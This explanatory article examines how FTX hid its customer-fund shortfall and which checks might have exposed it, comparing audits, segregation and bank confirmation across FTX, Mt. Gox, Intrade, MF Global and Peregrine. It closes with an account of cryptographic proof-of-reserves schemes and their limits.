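Bankman-Fried testified that he first learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt in October 2022 and was surprised. Ellison said that months earlier he had directed her to repay the lenders with customers' money. She, Wang and Singh all had cooperation agreements with the prosecutors and hoped for lighter sentences, so a jury had reason to be wary of them. But the code and bank records support much of their story. An engineer also secretly recorded a meeting in November 2022 at which Ellison told staff that the decision to use customers' money was Bankman-Fried's.

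Sun's testimony shows how little even a senior executive could find out by relying on colleagues. He was responsible for the company's legal work, including its promises to customers, but he took the word of managers and finance staff and did not check the bank accounts or wallets himself. He had drawn up papers for $2.17 billion in loans to executives, believing the money was Alameda's, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*. In August or September 2022 he learned of the liquidation exemption, which contradicted what FTX had told regulators, and asked for it to be removed, but FTX collapsed before anyone did so.

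### What customers, lenders and investors saw

FTX publicly campaigned for customer protection. Bankman-Fried told the US Senate about FTX's procedures for safeguarding deposits, as Gizmodo recounts, and wrote on Twitter that the exchange had "a long history of safeguarding client assets". FTX's website displayed the size of a fund meant to cover losses from failed trades. Wang testified that the figure was fake. A few lines of code produced it by multiplying the day's trading volume by a random number and scaling the result.

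FTX's terms of service promised less than its publicity did. According to Ray's second report, the terms never promised to keep customers' cash separate, and The Block reports that employees lied on the few occasions when a customer asked. Sun testified that the terms treated customers' assets as belonging to the customers. Ray and Sun can both be right, because the terms could have said that customers owned the assets without promising to hold them in separate accounts.

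Alameda showed its lenders false accounts. When one of them asked for its balance sheet in June 2022, Ellison drafted seven versions. Bankman-Fried chose one that concealed roughly $10 billion of borrowing from customers, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*.

Investors valued the exchange at $32 billion (Miller, 2026, *SBF's Legal Battle*). They included the venture capital firms Sequoia and Paradigm, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, all experienced investors with good reason to check. Temasek said after the collapse that it had spent about eight months investigating FTX and had reviewed its audited accounts, which showed a profit. Matthew Huang of Paradigm testified that FTX had told his firm that Alameda got no special treatment. Alameda's exemption from liquidation was in the exchange's private code, so Paradigm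 could have discovered it only by examining the code or asking someone who knew and was willing to talk.

The revenue figures were also unreliable. Singh admitted backdating transactions to lift FTX's reported revenue for 2021 above $1 billion, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts*. An investor who saw a famous name among the shareholders might reasonably have assumed that someone had checked all this, and each new investor strengthened that impression without adding much evidence for it.

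### What the auditors checked

FTX had two auditors. Prager Metis audited FTX Trading, the company behind the international exchange, and Armanino audited the smaller American business, FTX US. Neither gave an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to approve payments and keep accurate records. American rules generally require such an opinion only for larger listed companies. Ray could find no audited accounts for Alameda.

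This left the most important asset unexamined. If FTX's books showed that Alameda owed it billions, their accuracy depended on whether Alameda could pay, and that information was in Alameda's books. A clean audit of the American business was even less relevant, since most of the missing money belonged to customers of the international exchange. But an outsider who heard that FTX had audited accounts could easily assume that an auditor had examined the whole group.

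In September 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, accused Prager Metis of issuing two audit reports on FTX between February 2021 and April 2022 in which the firm falsely claimed to have followed professional auditing standards. The SEC said Prager Metis hadn't properly considered whether it had the skills and staff for the job, and hadn't understood the risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. It accused the firm of negligence, not of knowing about the fraud. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over the FTX audits. Armanino defended its work on FTX US but soon stopped auditing cryptocurrency companies.

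FTX deceived its auditors too. According to *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered* (Kirui, 2023), a senior lawyer helped former managers hide what they were doing. Ray accuses the lawyer of letting false information reach auditors as well as banks, though a person close to the lawyer denied that he knew about the misuse of customers' funds. The deception is a weaker excuse for the auditors because FTX's records were visibly in disorder. According to Ray's first report, 35 companies in the group kept their books in QuickBooks, a program for small businesses, and 56 produced no financial statements. Daniel (2023) writes that executives joked about losing track of millions of dollars. Bankman-Fried called Alameda "unauditable" in an internal message.

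In *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor whom the bankruptcy court asked to review the investigations, counted 195 law firms, accountants and other outside firms that had worked for the FTX group since 2017. Each had a limited task, and some received incomplete information. Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had helped to set up North Dimension and to document the executives' loans. At a hearing without the jury, he conceded that he had not told the lawyers that customers' money was funding the loans, and he could not recall discussing what North Dimension's account was for.

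### Warnings from inside

FTX paid more than $25 million to settle with six whistleblowers inside the group, according to Cleary, and hired the lawyer who had represented one of them. The settlements kept the complaints private when regulators and investors might have acted on them. The complaints covered a range of matters, though, and the settlements don't prove that all six whistleblowers knew about the shortfall. FTX also made other payments to departing employees that investigators could not clearly connect to any complaint.

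Brett Harrison, the president of FTX US, tried to make the American business more independent. He has said he wanted it to have its own executives, lawyers and software developers, and Bankman-Fried resisted. In April 2022 Harrison made a formal written complaint about how the company was run. By his account, someone acting for Bankman-Fried then threatened to fire him and destroy his professional reputation. Ray's first report broadly supports his account. It describes a president of FTX US whose bonus shrank drastically after such a dispute, and who was told by a company lawyer to apologise. Harrison left in September 2022.

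He says he did not know about the missing money and thought he was dealing with bad management. His complaint was still nearly right, because real independence would have meant separate people controlling separate accounts, and those people would have had a reason to ask where the money was. Ray also describes a junior lawyer who lost her job after criticising the lack of controls at Alameda.

### The run of November 2022

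On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of an Alameda balance sheet. About $5.8 billion of its $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, Changpeng Zhao, announced that his company would sell its FTT. Bankman-Fried later estimated that customers withdrew roughly $5 billion that day.

On Monday, November 7, 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." The same day, FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, saw a spreadsheet showing that the exchange was $7 billion short of what it needed. Bankman-Fried asked him to find legal justifications for the shortfall. Sun considered three, including the idea that customers had agreed to lend out their assets, and told Bankman-Fried that the facts supported none of them. Sun resigned the next day.

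FTX stopped most withdrawals on 8 November. Bankman-Fried testified that Binance signed a letter of intent to buy the exchange and backed out about a day later (Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct/Cross (Part 4)*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nine days after the balance sheet appeared.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison received two years, while Wang and Singh avoided prison. Ryan Salame, another executive, received seven and a half years for campaign-finance and money-transmitting offences. In June 2026 the appeal court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and an order to forfeit about $11 billion. That September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes'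 *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

Customers recovered far more than they had expected. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay about 98% of creditors roughly 119% of what FTX owed them on the day it failed, and payments began in February 2025. (Customers of a few regulated subsidiaries, such as FTX Japan, got their assets back sooner.) But the plan valued cryptocurrency at November 2022 prices, so a customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $16,900 and could expect about $20,000. When the court approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000, so that payment would buy about a third of one.

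### Was FTX only short of cash?

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX was illiquid rather than insolvent, meaning that it owned enough to pay everyone but couldn't turn it into cash in time. He testified that in early November Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX, and that there was therefore no "hole". Ray's team later raised enough to repay customers at 2022 values, partly by selling the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion, well over twice its cost. Bankman-Fried argues that if FTX could pay everyone in the end, it was never bankrupt in any meaningful sense.

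Lawyers and accountants do test solvency by whether a firm has more assets than liabilities, so White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* is a little unfair to call this Bankman-Fried's own novel definition. They also test whether a firm can pay its debts as they fall due, and FTX failed that test on 8 November. Whether it passed the first test depends on what Alameda's assets were worth.

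Many of the assets were worth much less in a crisis. Suppose a firm owes 80 and has 40 in cash, plus 60 worth of a token linked to its own success. On paper it has a surplus of 20. If customers lose confidence and the token falls by 80%, the firm has only 52 and is short by 28, even if it hasn't made a bad trade. FTT lost about three-quarters of its value on 8 November alone. Bankman-Fried testified that Alameda's surplus fell within days from close to $10 billion to "only a little bit above" zero, and that he took down his tweet for that reason. So even by his own figures, customers depended on a surplus that could disappear when they needed it.

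The later repayments are weak evidence that FTX had no shortfall in November 2022. The money came from asset sales over the next two years, as the market recovered, and from investments that could have gone badly. Customers bore that risk without agreeing to it, and they did not share fully in the gains because their claims were fixed at November 2022 prices. The exchange was also supposed to hold the specific assets customers had bought, but Ray told the sentencing judge that FTX.com had 105 bitcoins left at the bankruptcy, against customers' claims to almost 100,000.

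The courts did not need to decide whether FTX was solvent. Parker's ruling relies on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, which held that someone can commit fraud by obtaining money through a serious lie, even without meaning to cause a loss. FTX's customers were victims as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, even if he believed he could return it. White reports that another judge, Maria Araújo Kahn, observed during the appeal hearing that his false statements had concerned liquidity, not solvency. He had told customers that their money was safe and available when Alameda had already spent much of it.

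## Which checks would have exposed the shortfalls earlier?

Brokers and banks also hold other people's money, and regulators and accountants have six standard checks on them. These checks can require a firm to keep customers' assets separate from its own, compare what it owes with what it holds, let auditors question its bank, admit examiners without notice, have its internal controls audited, and disclose its dealings with its owners and their other companies. Intrade, Mt. Gox and FTX avoided most of these checks. Two American futures brokers, MF Global and Peregrine Financial Group, faced nearly all of them and still lost customers' money, while two regulated subsidiaries of FTX kept their customers' money safe.

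### Segregation

American law requires a futures broker to keep customers' money in separate accounts and forbids the broker to spend it. The bank must not treat the money as the broker's either. If everybody obeys, a broker can go bankrupt without its customers losing money. But keeping the money separate doesn't reveal a shortfall, and it prevents one only if the firm follows the rule or somebody else controls the account.

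MF Global appears to have kept customers' money separate from its own until the last week of October 2011. The firm had $6.4 billion in the government debt of five European countries, and its lenders demanded more collateral just as customers were pulling out. Miller (2013) recounts in *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform* that the firm used customers' money to meet overdrafts and collateral calls. The separation failed within days once the firm was desperate, and it filed for bankruptcy on 31 October, about $1.6 billion short. Customers eventually got everything back, but the final payments began only in April 2014, according to SIPC (2014), which protects customers of failed American brokers. When Intrade closed, Sethi admitted that MF Global should have made him warier of Intrade's promise to keep members' money separate.

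FTX Japan worked under much stricter rules. Japan began regulating crypto exchanges after Mt. Gox failed there and tightened the rules after a $530 million loss at another exchange, Coincheck. By 2022, an exchange had to put customers' cash in a trust, keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline and have auditors check that it held customers' assets separately from its own (Amaya, 2022, *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan*). FTX's main exchange kept almost all its coins in wallets connected to the internet, and a single employee could move them, The Block reports. At FTX Japan, the local team controlled the offline keys, according to CoinGape's *FTX Japan Might Soon Allow Fund Withdrawals to Its Clients*.

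FTX Japan let customers start withdrawing their full balances, in coins as well as cash, on 21 February 2023, 101 days after the bankruptcy filing (FTX Japan, 2024). Customers of the main exchange waited two years longer and received dollars, with their coins valued at November 2022 prices.

LedgerX, a derivatives exchange in the FTX group, never went bankrupt, so its customers had no losses to recover. The CFTC had supervised it since 2017. In *Why Congress Needs to Act*, CFTC chairman Behnam (2022) told senators that LedgerX had to segregate customers' property, hold enough capital to cover a year's costs and have an independent accountant audit its digital assets every year. Outside custodians held the cash and coins. LedgerX also had to undergo monthly, quarterly and annual examinations, according to Markets Media's *CFTC has feet on the ground at LedgerX*.

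Blockworks' *CFTC Commissioner* reports that LedgerX had agreed to offer only fully collateralized contracts, so its traders put up their whole possible loss in advance, as Intrade's did. But nobody outside Intrade made sure that the company left that money untouched.

Two subsidiaries are a small sample, and Behnam had reason to present LedgerX as a success because he was asking Congress for wider powers. Bankman-Fried might also have left both alone because they were small; FTX Japan held only about $140 million for its customers. But Behnam said that by the time of the bankruptcy LedgerX had more cash than all the bankrupt FTX companies combined, so it had money worth taking. The outside custodians probably made a difference.

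Japan's rule that exchanges keep 95% of customers' coins offline would have limited the March 2011 theft from Mt. Gox. The 80,000 coins stolen were about a third of all deposits, so customers had roughly 240,000. With 95% of those offline, the thieves could have taken at most 12,000. The rule would have done less against the long drain that began in September 2011, because staff refilled the hot wallet whenever it ran low, which let an undetected thief keep taking coins.

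### Reconciliation

A firm reconciles its accounts by comparing the total it owes its customers with the total it holds for them. American futures brokers must do this every day and telephone the CFTC immediately if they hold less than they owe. The result depends on which debts and assets the firm counts.

FTX's database balanced only because it subtracted Alameda's negative balance from what FTX owed everyone else. A proper reconciliation leaves that balance out. Until 2012, American regulators allowed a milder distortion. Brokers whose customers traded on foreign exchanges could set aside an amount based on the deposits those trades required, which could be less than the customers' full balances. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture* (Gensler, 2012) describes the rule change that ended this.

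A firm can also overstate its assets by counting a doubtful loan, such as Intrade's to its chief executive, as money it holds.

Someone also has to do the calculation honestly. *Damning Evidence in the MF Global Case*, a blog post by the futures broker RCM Alternatives, gives the figures for MF Global. On 26 October the firm reported $633 million more than it needed, when it was $341 million short. The next day it was $413 million short, but the reported figure stayed positive because of a $540 million manual adjustment and the omission of $200 million in outgoing payments. Peregrine also filed daily reports, which were based on forged bank records.

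Reconciliation would have helped most at Mt. Gox, where the man in charge apparently didn't know about most of the thefts. A monthly count could have revealed the ongoing losses by about the end of 2011, early enough to save many of the coins. Reconciliation would have helped less at FTX, where the people best able to do it already knew about Alameda's privileges. An outsider needed to see the result there and the data behind it.

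### Direct confirmation

In direct confirmation, an auditor asks a bank or other custodian what it holds for the audited firm, without going through the firm. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the firm's bank statements, but the check works only if the request reaches the bank.

Writing to the bank did not expose the shortfall at Peregrine. The founder, Russell Wasendorf, was the only person who could sign on the main customer account. He rented a post office box in Cedar Falls, Iowa, and forged a bank statement that gave it as the bank's address. When overseers wrote to the bank, he collected their letters and sent back statements he had altered with Photoshop and printed on an inkjet printer. He pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers over twenty years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *US Commodity Futures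 Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*.

Peregrine's outside auditor made it easy for Wasendorf to intercept her request to the bank. She relied on the firm's own accounting staff to prepare the request and the envelope, then posted it to his post office box. The CFTC (2013) permanently barred her from practising before it.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that oversaw Peregrine, did once receive the firm's true bank balance. On 13 May 2011, a bank employee emailed it to the NFA at the request of a Peregrine compliance officer who knew nothing of the fraud. The balance was $7.2 million, but Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million. Wasendorf heard about the email and on the next business day sent a "corrected" form with the employee's forged signature, giving $218.7 million. The NFA accepted it without question, and the fraud lasted another fourteen months.

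In the summer of 2012 the NFA told Peregrine that it was changing to electronic confirmation, which sends requests through a secure website to a verified person at the bank. Wasendorf authorised the change on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day, leaving a signed confession. The NFA then had Peregrine's staff bring the bank manager onto a conference call, and he put the balance at about $5 million, according to the NFA's president (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). The fraud ended before the new system had produced a result, apparently because Wasendorf expected a request he couldn't intercept.

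The NFA's leaders claimed some credit for this. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013) gives them less, because an NFA director had told an independent review that Bank of America stopped accepting paper confirmations after 2008, which was part of the reason the NFA adopted the better method.

A bank can confirm a firm's balance, but it doesn't know how much the firm owes its customers and may not know whose money is in the account. The account at Peregrine's bank had "Customer Segregated Account" in its title, yet the manager responsible for the relationship testified that he had no idea what the term meant. The money may also be promised to someone else. The CFTC argued that the same bank had taken the account as security for loans to Wasendorf and his company, which the bank denied.

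At FTX, an auditor who asked the banks about customers' dollars during the 2020 or 2021 audit would have found much of the money in accounts belonging to Alameda and its subsidiary. The auditor might have accepted Alameda as a legitimate payment agent, but would then have had reason to ask how much of the money was still there. At Mt. Gox, banks could confirm only the cash, so an auditor would have needed cryptographic evidence that the exchange controlled the bitcoins.

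### Surprise examinations

If a firm knows when the examiner is coming, it can borrow money for the day. An unannounced visit prevents that, provided the examiner checks the assets directly.

MF Global had such a visit. CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator responsible for checking on the firm, sent auditors without notice on 27 October 2011. They reviewed the firm's segregation reports and found them in order, according to testimony quoted by WealthBriefingAsia. CME said in a statement published by DerivSource (2011) that the firm appeared to have moved customer money after the review, perhaps in a way designed to avoid detection. Some transfers may well have come later. But SIPC's *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012) gives the bankruptcy trustee's preliminary finding that the shortfall began on 26 October, the day before the visit. If that is right, money was already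 missing when the auditors came, and reviewing the firm's reports did not reveal it.

Making checks unannounced would have mattered little at Mt. Gox, where the shortfall lasted almost three years and soon became too big to fill overnight. It would have been more useful at FTX, because Alameda might have borrowed cash from its lenders in time for a scheduled check.

### Internal controls and related parties

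An audit of internal controls examines, among other things, who can move money alone and whether the person who keeps the records also handles the cash. It can find a weakness before anybody exploits it, which none of the other checks does reliably. Such an audit might have helped MF Global. The firm's trustee concluded in *Testimony of James W. Giddens* (2012) that management had expanded the business without building up the treasury department and technology to match.

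FTX would have failed almost any such audit. The Block reports that staff used emojis on Slack to request or approve tens of millions of dollars in spending. Many employees had access to a password store with keys to billions of dollars in coins. Mt. Gox would have failed an audit in 2011 because its keys were unencrypted and its accounts unreconciled.

But an audit helps only if the auditor notices the problem. Peregrine's auditor gave it a clean opinion on both its accounts and its controls for 2011, even though Wasendorf alone controlled the customer account and the reporting on it. The NFA's examiners missed this too. According to RCM Alternatives, 18 of the 23 who worked on Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 had come straight from college, and someone interviewed for the independent review called the audits "essentially a paper exercise". The review found that the NFA had generally carried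 out its audits competently and followed the standard steps, which is consistent with that criticism if those steps were too weak.

Related parties are a firm's owners and managers, their families and other companies they control. Accounting rules generally require a firm to disclose important dealings with them, because a loan to the owner is more likely to be a bad one. Money from an owner can also be a warning. Peregrine lost more than $12 million between 2000 and 2011 while its owner, Wasendorf, put in more than $69 million, and no examiner reported this to the NFA's directors as a sign of trouble.

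Published accounts were the only check that exposed Intrade, but they came too late. If Intrade had filed its 2011 accounts within six months of the year's end, members could have read the auditors' warning by the summer of 2012 instead of in February 2013. An honest note in FTX's accounts about Alameda's debts would have been devastating, as the leak of Alameda's balance sheet later showed. But FTX was telling investors that Alameda got no special treatment, so it would probably have lied in the note too.

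### Which check would have caught which platform?

The dates below are judgments from the evidence, not findings by investigators. Intrade's are the least certain because the payments to its chief executive were much larger than the final shortage, so customers' money may have been intact for some time after the payments began.

| Check | Intrade | Mt. Gox | FTX | Does it depend on the firm's honesty? |
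| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segregation | Could have blocked improper payments from 2010, if a trustee held the money | Would have reduced the thefts from March 2011 | Would have kept customers' money from Alameda from 2019, if a custodian held it | Yes, unless an outsider controls the assets |
| Reconciliation | 2011 or 2012 | March 2011 | By July 2021, if negative balances didn't count | Yes, unless an outsider gets the underlying data |
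| Direct confirmation | 2011 or 2012 | Cash only; coins need another method | 2021, in the first audits | Not for the assets; yes for the amount owed |
| Surprise examination | Adds little | Adds little | 2021, if examiners checked banks and wallets | Yes, if examiners only read the firm's reports |
| Audit of controls | 2011 | 2011 | 2021 | Partly |
| Disclosure of related parties | Mid-2012, with prompt filing | No, because outsiders took most of the coins | 2021, if truthful | Yes |

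Direct confirmation depends least on the firm, though it covers only the assets. An outside custodian gives similar protection and can also refuse an improper payment. The other checks mostly test what the firm chooses to record or report, so they catch poor record-keeping more reliably than deliberate fraud. They become much stronger when an outsider can compare the firm's figures with the bank's. After Peregrine, the NFA proposed that brokers give overseers view-only access to customers' bank accounts, so that software could compare the balances with the brokers' daily reports.

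### Does hindsight flatter the checks?

The questions an auditor should have asked are easy to list once everyone knows where the money went. *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026), from the industry group Crypto Council for Innovation, uses this hindsight to match FTX's failures to the requirements of a proposed American law. The proposals are sensible, and some, such as qualified outside custodians, go beyond the rules MF Global faced. But MF Global was already banned from mixing customers' money with its own and required to report shortfalls, and it broke the ban anyway.

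An overseer without hindsight also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 firms, of which 10 have a shortfall. The check catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the sound firms because of typing errors and payments in transit. That makes 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Examiners who have cleared dozens of harmless discrepancies will be inclined to accept a prompt correction, which may be partly why the NFA accepted Wasendorf's. That is a weak excuse, though, because a gap of more than $200 million warranted calling the bank.

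Dishonest people also adapt to the checks they expect. Wasendorf used a post office box to defeat confirmation by letter. Someone at FTX might have found a way around electronic confirmation, for instance by leaving an account off the list, so the table probably overstates somewhat how well each check would have worked.

The costs of these checks vary widely. Electronic confirmation was cheap, at $23 to $115 for all of a firm's accounts at one bank on a given date, according to Bloxham (2012), in *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*. Bloxham suggests that some auditors still avoided it because it might reveal old frauds they had missed. She also notes that hackers might attack the system and that one company, which no regulator supervised, provided nearly all electronic confirmations. Examinations require staff, and in 2012 the CFTC had 35 audit staff to oversee four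 industry bodies, which in turn were responsible for more than 4,300 registered firms and individuals. Outside custody and offline storage slow withdrawals, and customers probably pay for them through higher fees.

A regulator also needs authority over the right company. The CFTC could examine LedgerX every month but had no power to look at the rest of FTX, so its good results at LedgerX did not protect customers of the main exchange. Intrade had asked the CFTC to regulate it, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The CFTC sued it instead, and Americans lost access to the exchange. The agency had never examined how Intrade held their money.

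## What can a proof of reserves prove?

A proof of reserves uses cryptography to show how many bitcoins an exchange holds, because no bank can confirm the number. It also totals what the exchange owes and lets each customer check that the total includes their own balance. The method is good at showing that the coins exist but much weaker at showing that the list of debts is complete. An exchange with a shortfall has a strong incentive to leave some debts out.

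### Showing control of the coins

The private key to a bitcoin address can sign a message as well as a payment, and anyone can check the signature against the address's public key without learning the private one. So an exchange can show that it controls the coins by publishing its addresses and signing a message with each key, and the public can add up the balances on the blockchain. The message has to include something new, such as the day's date, or the exchange could reuse a signature from before it lost the key. An exchange can also show control by moving the coins, as Mt. Gox did in 2011.

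Staff need the offline keys for this, but they can do the calculation without connecting those keys to the internet, as Dagher, Bünz and colleagues note in *Provisions* (2015). A signature doesn't show that the signer alone has the key. In late 2011 Mt. Gox could have signed for the coins in its hot wallet while a thief was taking those coins with a copy of the keys.

### Adding up the debts

The simplest way for an exchange to show what it owes is to publish every customer's balance, but few customers would like that. Greg Maxwell, a bitcoin developer, proposed a more private method called the Merkle sum tree, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string.

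Suppose an exchange owes four customers 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each customer has an entry at the bottom of the tree, containing their balance and a hash computed from the balance, their customer number and a random number. The exchange joins the entries in pairs. The first pair has a subtotal of 30 and the second a subtotal of 70, each with a hash computed from the subtotal and the two hashes below it. Joining the two pairs in the same way gives the root, with a total of 100. The exchange publishes the root so it can't show different trees to different people.

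To check, the fourth customer needs only their random number and two entries from the exchange, one for their neighbour, with 30, and one for the first pair, also with 30. They add their 40 to their neighbour's 30 to get 70, then add the first pair's 30 to get 100, recomputing the hashes as they go. If the result matches the published root, the total includes their 40. The number of entries halves at each level of the tree, so with a million customers, each needs only about twenty entries.

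Now suppose that this exchange has reserves of only 70.

| Accounts in the tree | Total owed | Reserves | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 70 | Short by 30 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 60 | 70 | Appears sound |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, −40 | 60 | 70 | Appears sound |

A tree that lists every balance correctly shows the shortfall. If the exchange leaves out the fourth customer, the shortfall is hidden unless that customer checks. Inventing an account with a balance of minus 40 is more devious, because all four real customers can then find their balances in the tree. In Maxwell's version, at least one of them would receive a negative subtotal, which good checking software would reject. In versions that hide the subtotals, nobody would see the negative number, so the exchange has to prove that no balance is below zero.

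FTX could have understated what it owed customers without inventing an account, because Alameda's real balance was negative. A proof that barred negative balances would have counted Alameda as zero and the other customers in full, so an honest one would have shown that FTX's reserves fell far short of what it owed.

### Who checks?

Most customers won't bother. If a fraction *a* of them check, chosen at random, and the exchange leaves out *F* accounts, the chance that nobody notices is about

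(1 − *a*)^*F*

If 1% of customers check and the exchange leaves out 100 accounts, the probability that nobody notices is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 accounts, it is below 1%. Large exchanges have millions of customers, so at this rate of checking, leaving out even a small share of accounts would probably be detected. But the probability depends on the number of accounts left out, not the money in them, so a dishonest exchange would do best to leave out a few very large ones. Dagher and colleagues expect customers with large balances to check more often, which would make such omissions easier to detect.

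Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) gives two reasons why the formula is too optimistic. An exchange can often predict who will check, because customers usually start on its own website, where it can see who has ever asked for a proof. One complaint may also achieve little, because customers forget recent trades and misread their balances, and an exchange can dismiss a lone critic on social media. The table shows how many accounts an exchange could leave out in Jump Crypto's model and still have a 90% chance of getting away with it if 1% of all customers check.

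| Complaints needed before anyone acts | Exchange can't predict who checks | Exchange predicts almost perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1,054 |
| 10 | 624 | 62,214 |
| 50 | 4,122 | 411,795 |

Jump Crypto doesn't claim that the most extreme figures are realistic. But an exchange that takes a day to answer requests could do something similar by putting back the customers who asked and leaving out others who hadn't.

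A customer who finds their balance missing can't prove it, as Dagher and colleagues concede. Exchanges change balances when somebody logs in with a password, so the customer has no signed record of what the balance should be. Outsiders would have no cryptographic way to tell an honest complaint from a false one made by someone with a grudge.

Some customers may agree to be left out. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes an exchange that offers a customer, Alice, first place in the withdrawal queue if she lets it record her balance as zero. Alice risks little, because if she begins to doubt that the exchange will pay her, she can run the check, complain that her money is missing and pose as a victim. If the fourth customer in the example above accepted such an offer, no one else could notice the omission.

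Mohamed and Karame would require a customer's signature for every change in their balance, so the exchange could not remove Alice's 40 unless she signed. That would also help with disputes. But customers would need keys to sign, and many people use exchanges precisely to avoid looking after keys. Jump Crypto suggests undercover auditors, who would open ordinary accounts and check them, and browser software that checks automatically.

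An exchange can prove with one signature that it controls a coin. It can't prove in the same way that its list of debts is complete, because the only sign of a missing debt may be in the records of the customer who is owed it. In general, proving that something exists is easier than proving that nothing has been left out.

### Hiding the numbers

Maxwell's tree reveals the exchange's total debts and some of its customers' balances. In the example, the fourth customer learns that somebody else has 30. The public list of addresses also shows how the exchange stores its coins. Exchanges cited these leaks as a reason to rely on trusted auditors instead, according to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post by one of Dagher's co-authors.

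Their protocol, also called Provisions, removes the leaks with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes that people can add together without opening. A commitment to a number *x* has the form

C(*x*) = *g*^*x* · *h*^*r*

where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is a random number that hides *x*. Multiplying the commitments to 10 and 20 gives a commitment to 30, because the exponents add up.

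To prove its assets, the exchange mixes its own addresses into a long list of other people's. It commits to a total and proves that this equals the sum of the balances at the addresses whose keys it knows, without revealing which addresses those are. To account for its debts, it publishes a commitment to each customer's balance, and each customer checks their own. Anyone can multiply these commitments together to get a commitment to the total debt. The exchange then proves that its assets at least equal its debts, without revealing either figure.

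The exchange must also prove that every balance is between zero and a fixed maximum. The maximum matters because the arithmetic wraps round, as on a twelve-hour clock, where moving forward eight hours has the same effect as moving back four. Similarly, a fake account with an enormous balance could have the same effect as one with a negative balance.

In 2015 a proof for two million customers took a few hours to compute and filled almost 20 gigabytes. Deng and Clark's *Xiezhi* proves the debts in under 10 kilobytes, and checking takes less than 8 milliseconds however many customers there are. It needs a shared setup that is safe only if at least one of the people who ran it was honest. Binance's system keeps an ordinary hash tree of balances and adds a zero-knowledge proof that they sum to the stated total, and Kraken, OKX and Gate use variations on it, according to Mohamed and Karame. A 32-core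 machine reportedly takes a minute to prove 700 customers' balances, or about a day for a million.

Keeping individual balances private makes it harder for outsiders to notice that some are missing, as *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) points out. The software can also be wrong. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) found that several well-known exchanges had implemented their proofs of debts incorrectly.

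### Borrowed coins and missing dollars

Even a complete list of debts can't show whether the coins belong to the exchange. An exchange that owes 100 coins and has 70 can borrow 30 the evening before the proof and return them the day after. If it publishes proofs once a month, it needs the loan for only a day or two each time. The lender may never hand over the coins, since it could sign the message for the exchange with its own keys.

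Provisions has an optional defence against exchanges that share coins. Each exchange publishes an extra code for every address it uses, and the same address always gives the same code, so a coin claimed by two exchanges shows up. But the defence only works if all the exchanges run their proofs for the same moment on the blockchain, and it doesn't catch a loan from a private investor. More frequent proofs make borrowing more expensive, because the exchange has to keep the loan for longer.

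Other debts don't appear in a customer tree. An exchange might owe customers 100, hold 100 in coins and have promised half of those coins to a bank as security for a loan. It would pass the proof, but if the exchange failed, the bank might take its 50 before customers were paid.

A proof of reserves also can't cover dollars, because a bank account has no public ledger and no key to sign with. It would have been useless at Intrade and would have missed the customers' dollars that FTX sent to Alameda. It would have helped most at Mt. Gox, where an honest proof in the spring of 2011 would have revealed that 80,000 bitcoins were gone, if Karpelès had published it.

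### Mazars and the regulator's warning

After FTX failed, several exchanges paid accountants to check their reserves. The accounting firm Mazars produced a report on Binance dated 7 December 2022, and another on Crypto.com two days later. The Binance report covered only "In-Scope Assets" on one date, according to Crowdfund Insider. It was an agreed-upon procedures report, in which the client chooses the tests and the accountant states the results without judging whether they were enough tests.

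On 16 December Mazars paused proof-of-reserves work for all its crypto clients, citing concern about how the public understood the reports (CoinDesk, *Auditing Firm Mazars Pauses Proof-of-Reserves Work for Crypto Clients*, 2022). Binance said that it had asked other auditors, including the four largest firms, and that they had refused (Michigan Public, 2022). A month after FTX's collapse, accountants had good reason to avoid work that customers might mistake for an audit, so their refusal doesn't show that Binance was short of money.

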